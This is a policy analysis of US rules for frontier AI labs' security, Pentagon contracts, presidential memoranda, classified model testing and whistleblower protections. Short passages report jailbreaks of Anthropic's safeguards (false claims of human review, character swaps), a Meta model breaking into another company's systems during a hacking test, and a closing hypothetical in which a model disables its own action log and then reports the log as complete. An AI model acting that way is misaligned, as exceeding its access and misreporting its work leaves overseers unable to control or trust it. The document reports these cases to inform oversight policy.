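Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) on June 2. It would require a reporting clause in every agreement under which a company develops or provides a frontier model for the Pentagon, including other transaction agreements. New agreements would need the clause starting 30 days after the bill became law, and the Pentagon would have 90 days from enactment to add it to existing ones. The secretary would decide which models count as frontier models.

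A lab would have 72 hours after discovery to report a theft of weights, a foreign adversary's attempt to obtain its secrets, a compromised supply chain, or tampering with its training data. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior by a model, such as deception or a large gain in hacking ability. A flaw that could let someone steal weights fits both lists, so it is unclear which deadline would apply. The Pentagon would have to settle this in the guidance the bill requires it to write.

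The clause would cover incidents involving any model the contractor develops or hosts. A lab would have to report the theft of its commercial copy, or of an unreleased model the Pentagon never bought. That scope is wider than even the broad reading of Section 1513.

A Pentagon under secretary would receive the reports. The secretary would forward them to several offices, including Cyber Command and the National Security Agency's AI security center, and notify the armed services committees within seven days. The Pentagon could stop using a model that someone had altered, and the intelligence agencies could look for the same attackers elsewhere. But the reports would also put descriptions of labs' weaknesses in many government offices, where foreign spies could look for them. Gillibrand's bill requires procedures to protect this information but leaves the details to the secretary.

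Other parts of S. 4656 would restrict the Pentagon's use of AI for nuclear launches, domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Some senators who support the reporting clause could vote against the bill because of these limits.

In October, Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the bill would give the secretary 180 days to write rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. These companies would have to disclose their security measures and who has access to their model weights and training, and certify every 90 days that the information was still accurate and complete. They would also have to report incidents such as the theft of weights within 72 hours, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying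 conduct within seven days.

The certifications could improve security even if nobody has stolen anything. A lab would have to keep an accurate list of who has access to its weights, and an executive who must vouch for that list every three months would have a reason to remove people who no longer need access. A knowingly false certification might also expose the company to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act.

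The $100 million threshold could exclude labs if the Pentagon applied it to the money it initially committed rather than to an award's ceiling. The four 2025 awards have high enough ceilings, but their initial commitments were all far below the threshold.

### Proposals for voluntary guidance

Representative Ronny Jackson submitted a proposal in June that also deals with insider threats at AI contractors but would not require them to report. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Pentagon 180 days to issue voluntary guidance for contractors on vetting, access controls and monitoring. Within a year, the Pentagon would have to assess the risks and revise the guidance. It would have until July 2028 to report to Congress on the results.

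Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly want the National Security Agency (NSA) to write a security playbook for models whose theft could severely harm national security. Their Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act would cover models that match or surpass experts in areas such as hacking or biological weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. The agency would interview experts, visit facilities and recommend ways to protect weights and model designs. It would send Congress two reports, each with a public version.

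Section 6601 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA already requires the NSA's director to develop guidance for defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service. Labs would not have to follow the guidance, but the Pentagon could turn it into binding requirements under Section 1513. The NSA would be a natural source for those requirements because it already helps set security rules for national security systems.

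| Proposal | Binding or voluntary | Companies covered | What a covered lab would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 4656 | Binding reports | Those that develop or provide frontier models under any agreement with the Pentagon | Report incidents within 72 hours or seven days |
| Banks and Gillibrand | Binding reports, plus voluntary guidance | Those with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to other conditions | Disclose security measures and who can reach the weights; certify this every 90 days; report incidents within 72 hours or seven days |
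| Jackson | Voluntary guidance | Those that develop, maintain or operate AI for the Pentagon and have access to AI systems or related technical information | Nothing |
| Young and Kelly | Voluntary guidance | Any developer of the most sensitive models could use it | Nothing |

### What a report cannot do

The reporting duties would require a lab to describe its security to the Pentagon, but not to meet a minimum standard. A lab at SL3 could comply by describing its defenses accurately every 90 days and stay at SL3. Officials might then demand improvements as a condition of the next award, but they would need to negotiate them or rely on the rules that Section 1513 orders.

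The deadlines also start only when a lab discovers an incident, so a 72-hour deadline would not have helped Google find Ding's first uploads sooner. The duty to report could make a lab less willing to search its logs, since anything it found might embarrass it in front of its customer. A contract rule that required monitoring as well as reports would reduce this problem.

S. 4656 is also clearer about weights than about algorithmic secrets. A lab would have to report any theft of weights, but the provision on stolen intellectual property applies only to attempts by a foreign adversary or someone acting for one. It might not cover Ding's theft, which the judge did not tie to the Chinese government, or the theft xAI alleges against Xuechen Li, who was leaving for an American rival. The bill leaves it unclear whether a lab would have to report such thefts as failures of access controls.

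### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

The yearly defense policy bill is the most likely way for any of these proposals to become law, because Congress has passed one every year for decades. The fiscal 2027 bill has had an unusually hard time. The House first rejected the terms of debate, then passed the bill 216 to 212 on July 22, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). In the Senate, a July 14 vote to take up that chamber's version failed with 50 votes, ten short of the number needed.

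The disputes had little to do with AI. Democrats in both chambers objected to the war in Iran, according to *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026). House Republicans attached the SAVE America Act, a contested voter identification bill that had already stalled in the Senate.

Senate leaders moved to take up the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) again on July 27. By October the two chambers were reconciling their versions, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) was still comparing the bill passed by the full House with one from a Senate committee. Congress had more work to do on the bill in early November, according to Federal News Network's *The terms that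 govern how companies bring innovation to government* (2026). This timing is late but not abnormal. The Congressional Research Service calculates that since fiscal 1977 these laws have been enacted an average of 45 days after the fiscal year begins on October 1, and the law containing Section 1513 was enacted on December 18.

An early House draft of the bill included a program for reporting, tracking and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The draft offered protection to people who disclosed problems but left other details vague. A program limited to Pentagon incidents could help with a fault in the classified copy but would not by itself require a lab to report a break-in on its commercial servers. Jackson wrote his amendment for the House bill too.

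The bill could also affect labs through provisions that don't mention AI. The House version would extend through 2035 a law that supports sharing information about cyberattacks, which could help labs warn one another and the government. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports that extension but opposes sections in both versions on rights to what contractors deliver. The Chamber says these sections would give the government broad rights to use every deliverable unless the contractor proved otherwise. If that rule covered model weights, the Pentagon might be able to pass a lab's model to other contractors for government work, which would give thieves more copies to target.

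## The presidential memoranda of 2024 and 2026

Presidents can order federal agencies to help protect AI labs without waiting for Congress. President Biden did so in NSM-25, a national security memorandum he signed on October 24, 2024. President Trump replaced it with his own memorandum, NSPM-11, on June 5, 2026. These memoranda bind the agencies that receive them and can affect a lab through what those agencies buy, investigate or offer, but a president needs a statute to impose a new duty on a private company.

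Biden had used such a statute, the Defense Production Act, in his 2023 executive order on AI to make some AI companies report to the government (Shaw, 2025, *The National Security Memo on AI*). He did not do so again in NSM-25, which gave agencies more than 80 assignments but imposed no safety or security obligations on companies.

### Foreign spies and "critical technical artifacts"

Section 3.2 of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made it US policy to protect AI companies' intellectual property and infrastructure from foreign intelligence services, and to help the companies where necessary. Biden gave the staff of the National Security Council and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) 90 days to review the government's intelligence priorities and recommend changes that would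 help identify threats to the AI industry. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* quotes Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, as promising "more resources and more personnel" for this work.

ODNI also had 180 days to identify critical nodes in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. A node might be a chip factory or a large data center. Agencies then had to reduce these risks as far as the law allowed. Both requirements applied only to agencies, so a lab could have ignored an intelligence officer's warning that hackers were targeting it.

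Biden also introduced the term "critical technical artifacts" for information that would make it substantially cheaper for someone other than the developer to recreate, obtain or use a model's capabilities. The definition includes model weights and, in some cases, training data and code. It does not depend on whether the government owns or uses the model, so it would cover the commercial copy of a lab's model as well as the classified one. General training methods fit the definition less well, because the information it covers is "usually specific to a single model or group of related models."

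Biden told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States to consider whether a deal would give foreign actors access to a lab's critical technical artifacts, or to training techniques and other algorithmic secrets. This was the part of Section 3.2 most likely to constrain a company, and Shaw expected it to make the committee block more AI deals. But it applied only to investments the committee could already review, and it did not require the lab to secure its servers. A rule that required labs to protect their critical technical artifacts would have closed most of the gaps in the Pentagon's contract clauses.

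### Testing, purchasing and clearances

Section 3.3 of Biden's 2024 memorandum made the AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, the government's main contact for developers who wanted their models tested. The institute had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, subject to the companies' cooperation. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Energy Department were to develop classified tests for hacking and nuclear risks, and labs could also choose whether to take part in these.

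These tests were meant to assess what someone could do with a model, rather than how easily someone could steal it. They could also add to the risk of theft. The Energy Department had to prepare for the "rapid and secure transfer" of companies' models to its test facilities, and each transfer would create another copy of the weights to guard.

The memorandum's acquisition provisions could eventually have led to a security requirement for labs. A working group from the Pentagon and ODNI had 210 days to recommend changes to the government's purchasing rules, including ways to measure and promote the security of AI systems. The council that writes those rules then had to consider proposing amendments. If it had adopted a security requirement, labs that sold to the government might have had to meet it. But Biden left that decision to the council, and he also asked the group to speed up purchases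 and simplify them for inexperienced companies.

Biden told agencies to expedite security clearances where appropriate, but only to relieve the government's own shortage of AI experts. A lab engineer who wanted to take part in classified testing would still have needed a clearance under the existing rules. Biden also gave the director of the NSA 150 days to issue minimum cybersecurity guidance for AI used in national security systems. Agencies had to follow the guidance, so it could have helped protect the classified copy of a model, but it did not cover the lab's commercial systems.

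### What agencies did before the repeal

Biden left office on January 20, 2025, two days before the 90-day deadline, so nearly all the work fell to an administration that had promised to undo his AI policy. Agencies completed some of it early. In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute set up a task force to coordinate tests of advanced models, with members from the Pentagon, the NSA, the Energy Department and several other agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* presents the task force as a way to carry out the memorandum. Hunton's *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders* reports that ODNI issued guidance the same month on how to acquire and use foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other AI products are built on.

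The task force continued after the change of administration. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by May 2026 the task force included more than ten agencies. The work on espionage is harder to trace, because intelligence agencies do not normally publish their priorities or lists of weak points. They may have done much of it in secret. Even if they completed every task, no lab would have had a new duty to protect its weights.

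### Trump's offer to willing companies

Trump signed NSPM-11 to speed up the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a decisive shift away from Biden's caution. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, argues in his half of Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that there was more continuity than change. Horowitz's description fits lab security better, because Trump, like Biden, relied on voluntary cooperation, though he offered labs more specific help.

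Section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, ODNI and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the country's most advanced AI. The agencies may share threat intelligence, help vet personnel, carry out joint attack exercises and improve data center security. They may also fund or conduct research that companies cannot do alone, and give labs technical support like that available to defense contractors.

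A lab can receive this help without a contract or classified access, so the NSA could help it secure the servers that hold the commercial copy of its model, or a model it has not yet released. Labs could also get help that they cannot simply buy, such as checks of job applicants against the government's counterintelligence files. RAND expected that labs would need the national security agencies' help to reach SL5, and the list in Section 4(c) covers much of what they would need.

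Trump specifically mentioned distillation. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, the White House had described in April how Chinese labs sent millions of queries to American models. To counter distillation, an agency could tell a lab which customer accounts the agency had linked to a Chinese company, and the lab could close them.

The agencies must try to build these partnerships, but they can choose which kinds of help to offer. A lab can refuse all of it, or accept the threat intelligence and turn down the attack exercises. A lab that accepts help does not have to reach a particular security level or let anyone verify that it has acted on the advice.

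### High-security computing and baseline practices

Section 4(b) gave White House officials 90 days to write a plan for advanced computing facilities for national security agencies, with "appropriate high security requirements." Such a facility could safely run the classified copy of a model. Letting labs also train their most sensitive models there might protect weights that would otherwise be on commercial servers. Trump did not order this, and construction would depend on money from Congress.

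Section 5(e) gave the Pentagon, ODNI and the NSA 120 days to develop a joint strategy and guidance that sets "baseline AI security practices for the national security enterprise." The enterprise consists of the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security roles, so the baseline would not directly bind a lab. It could still affect suppliers, because the White House's definition of AI security covers a system "from design through deployment." An agency following the baseline might ask a lab how it protected a model during training, and could make good protection a condition of purchase.

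A companion memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), sets out the NSA director's role in overseeing the cybersecurity of national security systems. The director is therefore a natural choice to enforce the baseline within government, but the memorandum does not extend that role to a lab's commercial business.

### Firm demands on suppliers

Trump's 2026 memorandum is much stricter about the government's ability to keep using the AI it buys. Section 2(c) orders agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means," that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, or prevent its use. A company also must not be able to make major changes to the system without the government's knowledge and approval. These terms followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use.

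Under Section 3(b), the responsible officials must, as far as the law permits, terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policies in Section 2. They can end a contract for default, when the company has failed to meet its terms, or for convenience, when the government no longer wants it. The order also covers subcontractors. A lab that supplies its model through a partner such as Palantir could therefore lose that business, even though Section 1513's security framework may not cover the lab.

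Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, but must personally report each exception to two senior White House officials within 30 days. Sharing threat intelligence is one permitted ground, so a lab could lose most of its government work and still receive warnings about spies if an agency head thought the warnings important enough.

A lab could meet all the demands about availability and still have weak security on its commercial servers. Suppose it gives the Pentagon full control of the classified copy and promises never to shut it down or change it without permission, but declines the NSA's help and leaves its commercial servers at SL3. A foreign spy then copies the weights from those servers. The classified copy still works, so the lab has done nothing that Section 2(c) prohibits.

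Tampering with the weights before delivery, by contrast, would let an adversary degrade a system the military depends on, so Section 2(c) gives agencies a good reason to demand contract terms that control changes to the weights. Agencies must also protect the confidentiality of the AI systems in the national security enterprise. An ambitious official could use that duty to demand protection for the lab's commercial copy of the weights too, but the lab could answer that its own servers are not part of the enterprise.

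Other parts of the memorandum could make theft easier. Trump wants agencies to adopt the newest models from several companies quickly, and to create exchanges for sharing models across separate secure networks. This reduces the government's dependence on any one supplier, but it also puts valuable weights in more places and gives officials less time to examine each lab's security before they buy.

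### The September and October deadlines

The 90-day deadline fell on September 3, 2026, and the 120-day deadline on October 3. The table lists the tasks most relevant to security.

| Deadline | Task | Does the memorandum call for publication? |
|---|---|---|
| September 3 | Plan for high-security computing facilities | No |
| September 3 | Policy on AI in national security systems | Not specified |
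| September 3 | Classified annex | No |
| October 3 | Partnerships with willing companies | No |
| October 3 | Strategy and baseline AI security practices | Yes, after White House review |
| October 3 | Test methods, including for high-security AI systems | Where appropriate, after White House review |

It is unclear whether the agencies met these deadlines, and none of the results appears to be public. In early September, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* noted that the 90-day period for a new directive on autonomous weapons was about to end, but this does not show whether the Pentagon finished the directive or any other task.

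The lack of announcements is weak evidence of delay. The agencies could have signed up several labs without announcing it, and the White House has no deadline for reviewing the security practices. The NSA, FBI and CISA issued their public warning about Chinese distillation in September. That is the sort of information Section 4(c) encourages agencies to share, although they could have issued the warning without the memorandum.

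Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had reached SL4 by the time of the security reviews reported in December. Any partnerships that began on time would have had only two months to help, too little for major changes to a data center, so this is weak evidence about whether the help will work. But labs and outside experts have not seen the baseline, so they cannot plan around it.

### Whether help should come with conditions

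Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the memorandum as a good start in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* and asked Congress to strengthen the AI provisions of the next defense policy law. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, emphasizes that the government is in a weak position because it depends on models that it did not design and cannot replicate. It therefore has to offer companies contracts, intelligence and research partnerships to gain influence over them.

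The government has practical reasons to begin with voluntary help. It has little experience defending a frontier training cluster and could write bad rules if it moved too soon. A lab may also be more willing to admit that hundreds of people can copy its weights if it won't lose a contract for saying so. Agencies could then use what they learn to improve the requirements that the Pentagon must write under Section 1513.

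The objection is that the government gives labs help they badly want and asks for nothing in return. Trump was willing to threaten companies with contract termination to keep their models available, so he evidently thought contracts gave him some power over them. He could have ordered agencies to use the same threat against a lab that repeatedly failed to protect its weights. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* raises a similar problem with the voluntary model reviews in Trump's June 2 executive order. One expert it cites says the unresolved question is whether Congress will make review a condition of selling to the government.

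The objection is strongest for contracts. The Pentagon can reasonably require a lab that wants its business to meet a minimum security standard for every copy of the model it sells, and to accept outside tests to prove it. The 2025 awards were too small to get labs to agree to this, but larger contracts might.

Putting the same conditions on threat intelligence or help with vetting would be riskier, because the labs that failed to qualify would probably be the ones that needed the help most, and a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to target them. The government could instead give basic warnings to every frontier lab and reserve its more expensive support for labs that agree to a timetable for reaching SL4. Agencies are free to negotiate such terms under NSPM-11, because Section 4(c) does not require the help to be unconditional.

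## Defense secrecy and outside scrutiny of model safety

A lab that takes on defense work has to keep some of it secret. This secrecy can protect a model from theft, but it can also keep outside researchers and the public from learning that the model is dangerous. Some secrecy rules bind individual employees, others bind the company, and public records exemptions only let agencies withhold documents.

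### What a cleared employee may publish

People with security clearances sign a nondisclosure agreement called Standard Form 312. The Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* reported that the agreement covered nearly five million people when the government revised it in 2013. Signers promise not to give classified information to anyone unauthorized to receive it, and must ask an official if they are unsure whether something is classified. The promise normally lasts for life, so it still binds a researcher who leaves the lab. It does not cover unclassified information, such as the results of an ordinary test on the commercial copy of a model.

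People with access to sensitive compartmented information sign a second agreement, which requires prepublication review. They must submit any writing that contains or relates to such information before they show it to anyone without access. The government has up to 30 working days to respond. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had not submitted for review, even though it did not claim the book contained classified information.

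A safety researcher who tests the commercial copy and uses nothing from intelligence work does not have to submit the resulting paper for review. But a researcher who has also read classified reports on how foreign groups attack AI models may struggle to prove where an idea came from. Submitting the paper is the safe choice, but a six-week review can cause the researcher to miss a conference deadline. Some researchers will probably decide not to write the paper.

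### What a contract lets the company release

NISPOM forbids a cleared company to disclose classified information to the public. The eCFR text also requires the company to get approval before releasing unclassified information about a classified contract, even in a sales brochure or shareholder report. Unless the agency objects, the company can disclose the contract's existence, general subject and usually its total value without approval. A lab could therefore announce a classified deployment but would need permission to describe how the model performed in it.

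The manual also bars a lab that learns classified information while working for one agency from sharing it with another, unless the agency that controls the information authorizes it. The lab needs similar permission to share the information with lawyers hired only for a lawsuit, and can give it to a court only on the government's instructions.

Many unclassified Pentagon contracts contain a broader restriction, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of information* clause. Under it, a contractor may not release any unclassified information about the contract or a related program without the contracting officer's written approval. The contractor must normally request approval at least ten business days before release and pass the same rule on to subcontractors. The clause exempts information that is already public and work that the Pentagon has formally designated as fundamental research.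 That research can't involve covered defense information, so a study that used controlled maintenance records would not qualify.

Neither rule covers everything a defense supplier knows. A lab can publish the results of tests it ran on its own model for its own business, including any flaw they revealed, because those results are not information about the contract. If it found the same flaw while fixing the Pentagon's version, it would probably need approval to publish the finding. Other transaction agreements contain such a restriction only if the two sides negotiate one, and the public rarely sees those terms.

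### Classified tests under the June 2 order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The order (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) directs the head of the NSA to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Agencies can share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate."

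Trump also ordered a voluntary framework under which labs can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements apply to this access. They presumably stop officials from leaking a lab's secrets, but the order does not specify whether they also stop the lab from discussing what the government found.

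A lab can't publish a classified test result that an official shares with it. It can still run its own hacking tests and publish the results. Except for Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, the government can't classify a company's independent results merely because they resemble the government's. Officials also can't legally classify information to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders are unlikely to notice if they do.

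### The framework the White House kept private

On August 4, the White House met with labs to discuss the framework. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the companies involved. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details, and that companies left out of the meetings did not know what the framework contained. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about this. A small lab might not know whether its next model was covered, or how to prepare if it was.

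Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* cites a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reviewed a draft of the rules and sent joint comments. The labs asked to keep running comparison tests during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that technology companies were also proposing ways to keep receiving federal contracts. A lab that discusses safety measures and future sales in the same talks has a reason not to criticize the result publicly.

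The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested records about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) presents the group's case for disclosure, which is that the executive branch was deciding which companies could release their models and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or independent experts, and had already retaliated against an AI company. The government first produced 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost uninformative.

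In September the two sides reached an agreement in the lawsuit. The administration nevertheless refused to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's letter of October 30 and its index of the withheld records, which ran to 60 pages:

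- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated July 31. The government cited national security, a cybersecurity law that protects shared information, and the privacy of its internal deliberations.
- A draft executive order from May, also seven pages, was the only record it listed on the framework's legal authority. It withheld the draft as part of those deliberations.
- Another 28 records, mostly emails to labs, identify trusted partners cleared for early access. The government withheld them partly because the names come from labs' confidential customer lists.

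The national security claim is plausible for parts of the framework, such as the point at which a model's hacking ability counts as dangerous. It is harder to see why releasing any sentence about deadlines, appeals or the responsible agencies would cause grave damage, yet the government found nothing it could release separately. No court appears to have ruled on these claims.

The Freedom of Information Act covers agency records, not company records. Its exemptions let the government withhold a document but do not stop a lab from discussing its own model. Even a successful request can take long enough for a lab to release a model and replace it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports a record backlog in fiscal year 2025 and an average wait of 171 days for a simple request at the Education Department.

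### Agreements with the Commerce Department's testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the Commerce Department. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it evaluate their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI made similar agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

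SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. Labs sometimes gave it versions with weakened safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. In Anthropic's case, testers got past the safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by swapping characters in the text. Anthropic fixed both flaws, which are now public.

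These agreements do not give the public a right to the results. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. CAISI is a civilian body and much of its work is unclassified, so the main obstacle to publication is probably the confidentiality promised to the labs rather than military secrecy.

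### Does secrecy make models less safe?

The argument that it does has four premises:

- Outside researchers find dangerous flaws.
- They need access to models and the freedom to publish.
- Defense ties reduce both.
- No body inside government makes up for the loss.

There is good evidence that outsiders find flaws. In 2023, researchers led by a team at Carnegie Mellon University published a method for automatically generating strings of text that defeated the safeguards of several leading chatbots. Warnings from Amazon researchers reportedly prompted the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. Outside testers also make mistakes. According to Fortune, a configuration error by the testing company Irregular gave a Meta model internet access during a hacking test, and the model broke into another company's systems.

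How much access researchers need depends on the flaw. Anyone with a subscription can look for jailbreaks, but few outsiders can test an unreleased model or one with its safeguards removed. Labs can fix flaws that researchers report privately, so publication is not always necessary. Publication matters more when other labs' models have the same flaw, or when a lab would rather not pay for the repair.

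Defense ties reduce access and publication mainly for the classified copy of a model, which uncleared researchers can't test at all. A university researcher who has signed no government agreement can still test the commercial copy and publish the results. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during safety tests, even though both companies had classified work.

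Indirect effects could be more important. If a lab moves its best safety researchers to classified projects, they will publish less, and a lab that wants government contracts may avoid findings that would embarrass its customer. Nobody has measured how often either happens, and papers that never appeared would be hard to count.

Government testers can replace some of the lost scrutiny. CAISI has had better access than most outsiders, and its work with Anthropic led to fixes. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the new review as a way to find and fix flaws before release. But the June 2 order provides for tests of hacking ability, so it might not cover a model that deceives its users but isn't exceptionally good at hacking. CAISI also has no permanent legal standing. It is a poor substitute for many independent researchers because its head can be removed so easily.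 Collin Burns, its appointed director, lost the job after four days because of White House concerns about his ties to Anthropic.

Congressional committees can receive classified information and question officials in private. On August 3, however, Senators Gillibrand, Schiff, Warner, Coons and Kelly had to ask the administration how it would classify models as security risks, which agencies would decide and whether developers could appeal. They wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Several of them sit on committees that oversee the military or the intelligence agencies, so their questions suggest that committee oversight was not yet working well.

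Some tests require classified knowledge. An evaluator can't judge whether a model's answer would help build a nuclear weapon without knowing how one works, and publishing the correct answer would be reckless. But experts with classified knowledge can still help build tools that uncleared people can use. In 2025, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration announced a classifier that separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. The agency's experts supplied indicators that the company's engineers could use without seeing weapon designs.

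Publishing detailed hacking tests could help attackers improve their own models, as Campus Technology points out. It could also spoil the tests, because developers might train models on the questions. Publishing the program's rules carries neither risk. In The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works."

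An opinion piece in Semafor notes that the country doesn't approve drugs or test cars in secret, but suggests that the government doesn't have much of a method to hide yet. The framework's length, seven pages, fits that view. If the testing program is immature, outside criticism would be especially useful now, while the program is still easy to change.

The argument is therefore a good reason to make some of the framework public, but not to leave the most dangerous test questions unclassified. The government could publish which kinds of models it tests, who decides, how developers can appeal and whether a released model met the standard. It could also publish technical findings after the affected labs had fixed the problems.

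### California's disclosure law and redaction

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest labs to publish information that defense customers might prefer to keep private. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish their approach to catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of those risks and describe the role of outside evaluators.

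A model built only for the Pentagon probably needs such a report too, because the act treats giving a model to any third party as deployment. But the lab can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal law. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years. A reader might learn that the lab had removed the results of a nuclear-risk test for national security reasons, but not how the model had performed.

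The act has wider exceptions for federal work. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. A secrecy clause in a Pentagon contract could therefore override a duty to publish. The exceptions do not cover a commercial model merely because its developer also has defense customers. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a lab that is allowed to withhold a classified finding still can't knowingly publish a report that contradicts it.

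Labs must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. Reports to the office are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymized annual summary. Congress could override such laws. Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would temporarily preempt certain state AI laws.

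### Where a cleared whistleblower can go

Since 2013, Standard Form 312 has included language preserving employees' legal rights to report wrongdoing to Congress and inspectors general. These rights let a cleared person disclose classified information to certain officials, but not to the public.

| Recipient | What a cleared lab employee can report | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's management | Any concern, with classified details only for cleared colleagues who need them | The lab may do nothing |
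| The Pentagon's inspector general | Contract violations or serious dangers to public safety, including classified evidence sent securely | The inspector general can investigate but can't order the lab to change its model |
| Congress | The same concerns, with classified evidence going only to authorized recipients | Intelligence work has its own procedure, which usually begins with an inspector general |
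| California's attorney general | Unclassified evidence of catastrophic risk or violations of SB 53 | The state has no general right to classified information |
| The press | Unclassified information that the employee is free to release | The main federal protections for contractors' staff do not cover it |

A federal statute bars defense contractors from punishing employees who make protected reports to the Pentagon's inspector general, Congress or certain other officials. Separate laws protect contractor employees who work for intelligence agencies. Lexaris' *48 CFR Part 252* lists standard Pentagon clauses that require companies to tell employees about their whistleblower rights and display hotline posters. These clauses do not automatically apply to "other transaction" agreements, and the statute refers to contracts and grants, so employees working under these agreements may have weaker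 protection.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It also requires large labs to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who maintains servers and notices a danger might not qualify, although other California laws could help.

The protected categories also fit some safety problems badly. Fraud on a contract clearly qualifies. But if a model occasionally deceives its operators and has not hurt anyone, an employee who reported it would have to show that this is a substantial and specific danger to public safety, and an investigator without technical help might disagree.

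### A dangerous behavior in both copies

Suppose a cleared engineer at the lab maintains the classified copy of its model and notices that, during long tasks, the model sometimes turns off the log of its own actions and then reports that the log is complete. The commercial copy has identical weights, so it probably does the same under similar conditions, and the lab's customers are using it to manage their computer systems.

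The military's prompts and the model's answers are classified, so the engineer can't show them to the commercial safety team. The weights and some general statements about the model's behavior are not classified. But the engineer learned of the behavior through a classified contract, so even an unclassified summary needs review before the lab makes it public. The engineer should ask the Pentagon's program office for permission to give uncleared colleagues a description that reveals nothing about the mission, such as "test whether the model disables logging during long tasks."

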